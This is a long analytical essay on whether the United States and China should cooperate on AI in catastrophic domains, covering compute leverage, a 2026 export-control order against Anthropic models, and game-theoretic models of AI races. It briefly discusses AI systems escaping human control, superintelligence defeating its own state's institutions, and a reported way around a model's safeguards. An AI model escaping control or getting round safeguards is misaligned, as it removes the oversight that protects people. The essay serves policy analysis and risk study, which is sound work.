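# The Case for International Cooperation on AI in Selected High-Impact Domains

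## The argument and the states that can act on it

International cooperation on artificial intelligence includes anything governments do to coordinate how they handle AI, from shared safety tests to treaties. One argument for it is that states competing over AI, above all the United States and China, should agree on rules in a few domains where a failure could be catastrophic, and can continue to compete elsewhere. These domains are nuclear and other military decisions, biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control.

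The United States and China already talk about such rules, which is odd given how they describe the technology. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described AI as a critical strategic contest with China and said that the United States would have 80% of the world's computing power by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026). Four months earlier, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Bessent had said that the two countries would “set up a protocol” on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors, such as criminals or terrorists. China's foreign ministry then confirmed plans for an intergovernmental dialogue, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). A government that wants 80% of the world's computing power may not want rules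 that bind it. This talk may be for show, or there may be things a state cannot get by winning the race. The argument for cooperation is an attempt to spell out the second possibility.

### Five steps

1. A few states have leverage over AI: they can change how people build or use advanced systems, through chips, computing power, models, markets or law.
2. These states compete, and none will give up an advantage for the common good.
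3. Some harms from AI would hit all of them, whoever caused the harm, and no state can prevent those harms alone.
4. In some domains the loss from such harms outweighs what a state gains by acting without rules.
5. In those domains an agreement can be worth keeping despite the risk that the other side cheats.

So rivals should cooperate in those domains, and may compete in the others.

Step 2 is a concession to sceptics. Readers who think better of governments can drop it, which makes the conclusion easier to reach. The argument depends mainly on steps 3 to 5, and each can fail even if the others hold. A government may accept that a harm would reach its own people and still prefer to run the risk, either because it expects to gain more without rules or because it expects to gain more than its rival would. It may also want the rule but refuse it because it expects to be the only one obeying.

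These three steps also have to hold for each domain separately. They might be true of engineered pathogens and false of military logistics, so the argument does not support a general treaty on AI.

### Cooperation, harmony and need

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) defines three terms that other writers use loosely. Cooperation includes both coordination and collaboration. Coordination means acknowledging shared views, or agreeing to pursue common goals independently and in parallel. The paper's example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent about AI without undertaking any joint work. Collaboration means pursuing shared goals jointly, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they tested models together.

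The political scientist Robert Keohane drew a different distinction in *After Hegemony* (1984), between cooperation and harmony. In harmony, each government pursues its own interest without regard to the others, and its policies happen to suit them, so nobody has to adjust. Governments cooperate when their policies would otherwise conflict and they change them to avoid the conflict.

The same event can be classified differently under the two schemes. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues list this among cases where rivals cooperate because reducing a risk takes collective action. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its policy depend on the other's, and that the two governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. On that reading it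 was harmony, since each government stated what it would do anyway. Harmony is welcome, but it is weak evidence for the five-step argument because it does not show that either government would accept a rule that required it to give something up. The argument therefore needs to include Keohane's condition in its broader use of "cooperation", so that states cooperate, by coordinating or by collaborating, when they adjust what they do in view of each other.

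It also turns on the word “need”. Shared rules are useful if both sides are better off with them. They are needed only if no state could get the same protection by itself, however much it spent. The reasons that Bucknall and colleagues give for past cooperation between rivals fall on both sides of this line:

- The International Space Station and the ITER fusion project pooled costs and expertise. That is useful, and for a rich enough state it may be no more than useful.
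- In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. This made Americans safer and took no bargain at all, because one side could simply give the thing away.
- Under the Open Skies Treaty, states let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory. No state can open a rival's airspace by its own decision, so here the agreement did what unilateral action could not.
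- American and Chinese agreements against money laundering through cryptocurrency deal with criminals who can move to whichever country is not looking.

Permissive action links are a difficult case for the claim that shared rules are needed. If a state can remove a danger by improving its own safeguards and publishing the method, it should do that, and no treaty is necessary. Step 3 is true only of harms that would remain after states had taken such measures.

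That limits step 1 in two ways. Few enough states must hold leverage that an agreement among them would change what happens. More than one state must hold it, because a single state with all the leverage could impose the rule without partners.

### Who holds what

American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, Google and Amazon supply much of the remainder, and Huawei has a small but growing share, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index (2026). One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, and it relies on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. The first Trump administration and then the Biden administration exploited this reliance on ASML by pressing the Dutch government to stop the company from selling its most advanced machines to China. China has its own leverage over raw materials, and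 in 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths and magnets.

Huawei is China's main competitor to Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the performance of each company's chips by the number it makes, and expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. They think Huawei will improve a great deal by 2030 but won't catch up, because US export controls constrain its main routes to growth. The US could also choose to close China's gap in computing power by selling it Nvidia chips. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), in an analysis that argues for keeping the controls, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home before 2028 or 2029.

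The size of the United States' lead in installed computing power depends on what one counts. Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI hardware, traces chips through customs records, which works because nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the group's October 2026 figures. An older Epoch AI dataset compares the performance of large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), the usual kind of AI chip. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering has given national shares of “global computing capacity” in general, as reported in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026). *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) measures data centres by the power they can supply.

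| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power, chips acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 何 |
| Performance of GPU clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |
| Computing capacity of all kinds, September 2026 | 46% | 21% | Li |
| Data-centre power, 2026 | 56 gigawatts | over 24 gigawatts | Everlyn and colleagues |

These figures conflict less than they seem to. The regions that Everlyn and colleagues track add up to about 111 gigawatts, of which the United States has half and China a little over a fifth. That is close to Wu's split. China has buildings and electricity but lacks good chips. It holds about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% of the computing power. The first two rows are the relevant ones for training advanced models, and the American lead in them is still growing. In the first half of 2026, the United States took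 78% of the new supply.

Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia is probably one of the largest AI sites in China, yet it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI, bases this estimate on satellite images. The type, size and number of the cooling units indicate how much heat the buildings can shed, and therefore how much power the computers inside can draw. Combined with Huawei's chip sales, this gives about 113,000 chips in operation, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, the customary unit of comparison. The method is indirect, and the 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

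Chinese companies make up some of the shortfall by renting computing power from foreign cloud services. This remote use is equivalent to one million H100s in 2026, a dozen times Horinger's capacity, and should reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post. Renting helps developers but does little for their government's leverage, because the machines remain subject to another country's law, often that of the United States. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

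The gap in models is much narrower. The leading frontier models (the most capable at a given time) are American and closed, meaning the developer keeps the model on servers it controls and customers send in requests. Chinese developers mostly publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days by finding when a public closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

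Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret, as one would expect if developers tune their models to the public tests. Raschka notes that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Three to ten months is therefore a fair range, but the true distance from the best unreleased systems is unknown.

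Open weights give China unusual leverage. Beijing could stop a company from publishing its next model, but no one can withdraw a model whose weights are already public.

Market access is the most available source of leverage for states that train few frontier models. The European Union's AI Act sets conditions for any company that wants to sell AI in the EU, wherever it trained its model. China's market gives Beijing similar leverage over foreign companies, but less over American AI developers that do little business there.

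### The export-control order of June 2026

Law can work faster than any of these. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards to block sensitive requests about hacking and biology. Three days later, a US government directive suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same day. The ban covered the company's own non-citizen employees, and Anthropic argued that its scope left the company no choice but to switch off both models for everyone, as Fortune (2026) reported.

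The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It objected that the demonstration it had seen found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company said that recalling a model over such a finding would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to everyone. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the government never published its side.

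The directive's most likely legal basis is the 2018 export-control statute, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The statute allows the Commerce Department to tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had sent such letters fairly often about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, but never one as broad as this directive.

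On 30 June, after 18 days, Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported, and Anthropic promised to begin restoring access the next day, in a notice that Willison (2026) reproduced. (Two weeks later MacCarthy and Schonander still described Mythos 5 as open only to approved American users. The Commerce letter covers both models, so any limit that remained probably had another basis.)

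There have been other such episodes. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. In August the administration reportedly settled an unpublished framework for frontier models, which the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) judges to be “voluntary” in name only.

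The June order is a very clear test of step 1. A single letter took a product away from hundreds of millions of people in an evening, with no vote and no treaty. It worked because the models ran on servers that an American company controlled. A similar letter to the publisher of an open-weight model would have stopped that publisher from distributing it further, but every downloaded copy would have kept running. The order also did not apply to any Chinese developer. American law can restrain American companies, and through them foreign customers, but it cannot make a rival's laboratories adopt a guardrail (a rule, test or technical safeguard that limits what a system can do or how people may use it). The United States has more leverage than any other country but still needs partners.

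### Two states, or more

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a handful of countries that develop AI, with the United States and China far ahead. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026, attributes nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models to those two countries. The database includes only selected models, so the chart doesn't measure any country's whole AI industry. Still, the two governments could cover almost all training of today's most capable models.

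It is less certain that their rule would hold. If the United States has 72% of AI computing power and China about 10%, everyone else has just under a fifth, or around three million of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI estimates exist worldwide. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Other countries therefore have the hardware for about thirty of the largest training runs at once, although in practice it belongs to many owners who use it for other things. These countries currently stay behind because they lack money, talent or interest, and a rule that slowed the two leaders would make catching up more attractive. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to deal with a few states that refuse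 to comply, but he argues that tracking itself could become infeasible if such states had enough untracked chips.

A rule on chips between two states would need the cooperation of Taiwan and the Netherlands from the start. A rule on how people use models, rather than how companies train them, would need many more governments, because a model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, objects to the two-player picture altogether. His project analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the United Nations, the OECD, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. He expected fragmentation but found that the bodies were reaching similar priorities by different routes. On transparency, for example, ASEAN wants citizens told when AI affects a decision about them, while the African Union wants explanations that make sense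 in local terms. He argues that this convergence is more durable than a negotiated deal because it does not depend on diplomatic goodwill. He also argues that states with little hardware gain influence by hosting the talks and drafting the first texts. The OECD's non-binding principles of 2019 had become the G20's baseline by 2024.

That is good evidence about who defines the terms of AI governance, but weaker evidence about who can stop anything. Agreement reached without negotiation is close to what Keohane called harmony. Except for security cooperation, the shared priorities Turbov lists, such as accountability, data protection and workforce adaptation, also have little to do with the catastrophic domains. No combination of these bodies could halt a training run in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia against the wishes of the government there. But they could extend a rule to the countries where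 developers might otherwise move, and give it a standing that an arrangement between Washington and Beijing would lack. The two leaders cannot easily do either themselves.

### Falling costs

The most serious objection to step 1 is that leverage based on scarce computing power shrinks over time as developers learn to do more with less. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years. At the high end, it would take fewer than 30, which is too few for customs offices to notice.

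These estimates are for a fixed level of capability, but developers spend the savings on stronger models, for which the largest clusters still matter. Ownership of those clusters has become more concentrated even as costs fell, with rising shares held by the United States and its five biggest cloud companies. New chips also still come from a few factories, which Barnett thinks makes them much easier to track than chips already sold. So the few states with leverage over the newest models will probably keep it for some years.

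The American and Chinese governments will not keep control over any particular ability. If a model becomes dangerous once it can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the first dangerous model will probably be a closed American one, which Washington could act on with a letter like the one Anthropic received. At the current pace, an open-weight model with the same ability, probably Chinese, will follow three to ten months later, and after that neither government can take the ability back. Washington can delay the first dangerous model, and Beijing can delay the open-weight one.

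## Why rival states distrust cooperation and when they choose it

Washington and Beijing could give each other some time, but only if each relied on the other to do its part. Realism, a family of theories about international politics, explains why governments hesitate to rely on each other. It starts from the fact that no higher authority makes states keep their promises. A government cannot be sure what its rivals intend now, let alone in ten years. Each state must therefore look after its own security, which realists call self-help.

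The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that states can drift into arms races and wars even if all of them are content with what they have. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so a rival that honours a deal today may drop it after the next change of government. Obeying a rule alone may also ruin a state, even if the rule would protect everyone if all states obeyed it.

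Realism is a theory about states, but it can also apply to AI, which companies build. Realists accept that companies matter, but expect governments to take over when the stakes are high enough. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) quotes the realist Kenneth Waltz: “when the crunch comes, states remake the rules by which other actors operate”. The order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 fits this expectation well.

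### The security dilemma

States can seldom make themselves safer without making other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. Jervis gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy of its own, British leaders believed it was directed against them. Jervis thinks they were right about that but overlooked what their own navy could already do to Germany.

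AI systems that find flaws in software create the same problem. An American agency that uses one to repair its own networks also learns how to break into Chinese networks that run the same software. Chinese officials cannot tell from outside which use the agency intends.

The security dilemma gets worse when leaders do not know they are in it. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember the Biblical line that the guilty flee when no man pursues. On that view, a Soviet objection was a sign of Soviet guilt. Leaders can also make the opposite mistake, as the British did in the 1930s when, anxious not to repeat 1914, they took Hitler for a man with limited and legitimate grievances. A government that understands the dilemma knows that a frightened rival can look aggressive, but it still has to find out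 whether its rival is frightened or aggressive.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Two simple games show how much room this leaves for cooperation. Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing (developing AI at full speed) and pacing (developing it only as fast as safety work can keep up). In the tables below, 4 is a government's best outcome and 1 is its worst, and the American number comes first.

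In a prisoner's dilemma, each government would most like to race while the other paces.

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a stag hunt, each would most like both to pace.

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US paces** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the stag hunt, a game based on a story by Rousseau, hunters can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. A government is in this game if it thinks the lead it would gain by racing alone is not worth exposing itself to the risk of an AI disaster.

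The tables differ only in whether 3 or 4 goes to the government that races alone, but that changes what an agreement has to achieve. In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by racing even if it trusts China completely, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if China paces and 2 instead of 1 if China races. In the stag hunt, its only reason to race is fear that China will. If the numbers measure how much the United States values each outcome, pacing becomes the better choice once it thinks China is more than 50% likely to pace, so inspections that raise its confidence above that level are enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement must also penalize cheating.

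The worse off a government would be if it paced alone, the more confident it must be that its rival will pace too. If the payoff from pacing alone were 1.5 instead of 1, the threshold in the stag hunt would fall from a half to a third. Jervis considers the fear of being exploited the strongest driver of the security dilemma. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait to see what a troublesome power would do because the sea protected it, but Austria had strong neighbours on every side and could not. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb was also about how vulnerable a country would be if its rival got ahead. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain. The disagreement over racing China to advanced AI is much the same.

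Governments can limit their losses from cheating by inspecting each other to get early warning of it, or by splitting a large bargain into many small ones so that neither side loses much before it discovers the cheating.

Making a breakdown in cooperation more frightening is a less reliable way to encourage cooperation. If a race becomes the worst outcome for both sides, a prisoner's dilemma turns into Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each would rather swerve than crash, so the driver who seems less likely to swerve gets his way. A government that loudly warns that an AI race would end in disaster may therefore encourage its rival to race, because the rival expects it to back down. The warning helps only if both governments also fear winning alone. Then neither would want to race whatever the other did, which Keohane called harmony.

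A government can also miss the cooperative outcome by never considering it. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It described what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would. An argument for racing that compares only an American victory with a Chinese one also leaves out cooperation.

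*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) describes both games as usually inadequate and calls for better models of how states enforce agreements. The standard solution to the prisoner's dilemma is to repeat it, since players who expect to meet again indefinitely can lose future cooperation by cheating now. But *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay for students of international relations, points out that there is no second round if one side can eliminate the other. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether AI could give a state that ability, which also affects how much a state should worry about its rival's gains.

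### When a rival gains more

Keohane and other liberal theorists assumed that a state judges a deal by its own gains, and that cheating is the main obstacle to cooperation. Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that they had misunderstood realism. In his view, states also care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a partner, because that partner may later use its gains against them. A state may therefore turn down a deal that would make it much better off if its partner would gain more.

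A simple formula shows when this happens. A state values a deal at its own gain minus *k* times its rival's gain, so it ignores the rival's gain when *k* is 0 and cares only about the difference between the two gains when *k* is 1.

Suppose the United States considers selling AI chips to China in a deal worth 25 to the United States and 60 to China. These numbers come from an abstract example of Lieshout's. If each state subtracts *k* times its rival's gain from its own, the United States values the deal at 25 − 60*k*, which is negative when *k* exceeds about 0.42. China values it at 60 − 25*k* and would accept at any *k* up to 1. An American government with a *k* of 0.5 would therefore refuse the sale, even though both countries would gain from it.

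Now suppose a deal would prevent an engineered pandemic that would cause a loss of 50 for each country. The United States values the deal at 50 − 50*k*, or 50(1 − *k*), which is positive for any *k* below 1, even if the rivalry is strong. At 1 the United States is indifferent, and above 1 it would accept harm to itself in order to hurt China. The losses can also differ somewhat. With a *k* of 0.8, the United States accepts the deal as long as the loss it avoids is more than 80% of China's. The harms in step 3 of the argument for cooperation therefore have to be similar for both sides, and the more intense the rivalry, the more similar they have to be.

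Grieco's formula is more favorable to cooperation because it applies *k* only to the gap between the two gains. With a *k* of 0.7, the state that gains 25 while its partner gains 60 values the deal at 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, and accepts. (A *k* of 0.7 in Grieco's formula has the same effect here as one of about 0.41 in the simpler formula.) Lieshout uses this example to show that Grieco's formula allows more cooperation than his prose suggests. When the gains are equal there is no gap, so states accept a deal that averts an equal loss whatever the value of *k*.

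Lieshout also objects that a state must measure its gains against what would happen without the deal. It may resent an ally gaining far more from an alliance than it does, but still join if the alliance saves it from destruction by a common enemy. Terrorists with an engineered pathogen would be such an enemy, and so would an AI system that had escaped human control.

A more radical complaint, made in the essay on absolute and relative gains, is that all gains are relative, because whatever states might fight over can be divided, and a larger share for one is a smaller share for the other. When India accepted the existing border with China in 1993, it got less than it wanted, whatever goodwill followed. This view seems right for territory, and probably for a limited supply of advanced chips. It does not apply to preventing a pandemic, because one country's safety does not reduce the other's.

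But an agreement is harder to keep than to accept. In the stag hunt above, if the United States races while China paces, the American payoff falls from 4 to 3 and China's falls from 4 to 1. If *k* is above one third, China's loss outweighs the American loss for the United States, which then prefers to break the agreement. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both governments still prefer pacing together to racing together, but neither can rely on the other's self-interest to keep it to the deal.

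Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, similarly concluded that relative gains impede cooperation between two states and help to justify treating world politics as a prisoner's dilemma. But he found that they matter much less if the original game was not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still when more than two states compete. With many competitors, a state that refuses a deal in order to hold back one rival may fall behind all the others. Grieco replied in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993) that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal offered a further proof that his result did not depend on those assumptions. This dispute matters less for AI than for trade because the United States and China hold most of the leverage over AI. That makes AI close to the two-state case,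 in which Snidal agrees that relative gains impede cooperation.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traces states' concern with relative gains to the constraints they face, where earlier writers had simply assumed different preferences. In the formula, *k* then depends on whether a rival could turn its gains into a threat, so the same government can have a high *k* in one area and a low *k* in another. The United States can sell China soybeans but refuse to sell it chips without changing its ultimate goals. Grieco thought Powell's model constructive but said that it left out other reasons for sensitivity to relative gains. Powell's approach still gives a way to estimate *k* for AI, by asking what a state would stand to lose if it fell behind.

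### Cooperation as self-help

Some of the best arguments for cooperation between enemies come from people who accept realism. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, limits its violence if it comes, or reduces the cost of preparing for it. They regarded it as part of military strategy. Two enemies may disagree about nearly everything and still share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants.

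Their definition covers unspoken understandings and unilateral steps as well as treaties. The permissive action links that Washington shared with Moscow would count. So would better protection for Soviet missiles, which Jervis recalls some American analysts around 1960 thought would benefit both sides. A Soviet government that expected its missiles to survive an attack would have less reason to fire them early, though the United States would lose some of its power to threaten it.

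This approach has modest aims. In a later essay on arms control, Jervis drew the realist conclusion that only a world government could eliminate the possibility of war. Arms control can at most make war less likely or less terrible.

Charles Glaser took the idea further in “Realists as Optimists: Cooperation as Self-Help” (1994–95). He argued that self-help gives states no general reason to prefer competition. A state that signs an agreement risks being cheated, but a state that refuses one may lose the arms race that follows, or win it and leave its rival so insecure that the rival becomes more dangerous. Restraint can also be evidence of a state's motives, because limiting weapons would hinder a state with aggressive plans more than one without them. Glaser concluded that a state should cooperate whenever competing is the riskier choice, which depends on conditions such as how easily it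 can defend itself.

The same essay on absolute and relative gains mocks this as an attempt to rescue realism, and questions how self-help would produce cooperation in practice, since Glaser says little about institutions. Inspections and small bargains of the kind Jervis describes partly answer that question. A harder problem for AI is that Glaser's comparison requires some idea of the downsides of a race and the benefits of winning it, and people disagree greatly about both.

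### How much winning would be worth

The usual argument for an AI race is that the first state to build a sufficiently advanced system could dominate all the others. This could be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the best humans at every cognitive task, or artificial superintelligence, which would vastly exceed them. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this premise for the sake of argument, and also assumes that states are rational, understand what is at stake, and put their own survival first. It concludes from these assumptions that racing is a mistake.

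If a rival's superintelligence would put a country at the rival's mercy, that country has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds, or to steal its results. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the racing state might avoid a serious risk of war, but each has a problem. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence would mean for them, but then they would not be racing. The state might keep its project secret, but the enormous data centres would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold back because they think they can still win, but then the race is too close to leave time for safety.

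A state that got past this danger could still lose control of its system. A system able to defeat every foreign army could presumably defeat its own country's army too. The sudden jump in ability that made the advantage decisive would also leave little time to develop controls. And if the controls worked, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American project to defend democracy might end democracy in the United States.

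Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They do not expect governments to show restraint out of concern for humanity. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% risk that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so a government that cares about its own survival will go ahead. By the same arithmetic, an agreement would change that decision only if it reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to less than 10%.

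Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach the same conclusion more gradually. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other races. They then revise the numbers:

1. Racing brings many separate dangers, including nuclear war and misuse, so they reduce the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1.
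2. The winner may not gain a decisive advantage, so they reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3.
3. Cooperation on safety brings benefits of its own, so they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5.

The first revision leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma: each country still does better by racing, whatever the other does. Many warnings about AI races go no further than this, so they give governments no reason to stop racing on their own. The second revision produces only a tie between restraint and racing alone. The third turns the game into a stag hunt by assuming that the two countries can cooperate well enough to enjoy the benefits. The numbers are too pessimistic in one respect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave the value of pacing alone at 0, but losing should be less terrible if winning is less decisive.

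The next table compares these payoffs with those of the earlier games. “Confidence needed” is how likely a rival must be to pace for pacing to be the better choice. “Highest *k*” is the value above which a state would rather break an agreement that its rival is keeping. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs matters, so the results illustrate the logic and are not estimates.

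| Game | Both pace | Race alone | Both race | Pace alone | Confidence needed | Highest *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | no level is enough | none |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.33 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% | 0.40 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% | 0.80 |

Restraint looks easy under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, since a government would need only 11% confidence in its rival. But if superintelligence did bring decisive power, Powell's reasoning suggests that *k* would be close to 1, and an agreement between rivals would no longer enforce itself. The prospect of decisive power makes the race dangerous, but it also makes each side more determined to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman could reply that their payoffs already include the danger of falling behind, so adding *k* counts it twice. That is a fair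 reply, but their case then depends on whether a government would value mutual restraint above a lead of its own. A government that expects the leader to keep control of its system and escape attack will prefer to lead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. A state may need to be many steps ahead, and each step may be easier to copy than to achieve first. Rivals can steal a model or train their own on its outputs, and a desperate rival can sabotage data centres. Better AI also does not immediately produce more drones. They have in mind gaps like the present one, with Chinese open-weight models some months behind American models. They accept that the lead could grow quickly if AI systems began to speed up AI research, but argue that such speed would make loss of control more likely, and that a state that had lost control of its AI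 would have no advantage to use.

Nuclear weapons are another reason for doubt. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in a first strike. The opponent could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect key systems from networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions. Fearon worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction, which would threaten both countries. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may still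 attack.

The case for racing therefore holds only if the winner gains a decisive advantage and can use it safely, and if the rival is likely to race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also dispute this last premise, because racing can persuade a hesitant rival to join in. In 2025 they thought no real race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers were still moving between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. That view is harder to defend now that Bessent calls AI a strategic contest, but Chinese developers still publish their models, which would be odd in a race for decisive power.

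Contrary to the usual worry about speed, Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that faster AI development would shorten the dangerous period. She thinks the danger comes before AGI arrives, while rivals are unsure what the other side can do. The United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba under that kind of uncertainty between 1945 and 1962. Once AGI existed, it could also help leaders predict how a rival would interpret sanctions or a blockade, which might prevent some misunderstandings.

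Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so acceleration will save little time. More importantly, she assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through signs such as test results and the scale of training runs. But competition gives developers a reason to hide what they have. Visibility is also uneven at present. American officials can download and test China's open-weight models, while Beijing cannot examine the strongest systems that American companies keep private. Kreps acknowledges that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may put itself at a disadvantage, which she calls a genuine prisoner's dilemma.

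Miles Brundage, who argues against Kreps in the collection, thinks speed itself is the danger. He reports that developers once held finished models back for many months, whereas by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did. Kreps can accept all this and still prefer a fast, open race to a slow, secret one. But an open race would first require the United States and China to agree on what to show each other and how to do so without revealing secrets the other could use.

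## When restraint serves self-interest: models of an AI race

Economists and political scientists have used formal models to ask when rivals would slow down, and whether seeing each other's progress would help. They specify what each side can do, what it knows and what it wants, then look for an equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither side would gain by changing alone. These models cannot predict what Washington or Beijing will do, but they can identify conditions under which two selfish players would hold back without any goodwill between them.

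### Early models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, which is subtracted from its capability. The team with the highest result wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals its safety level.

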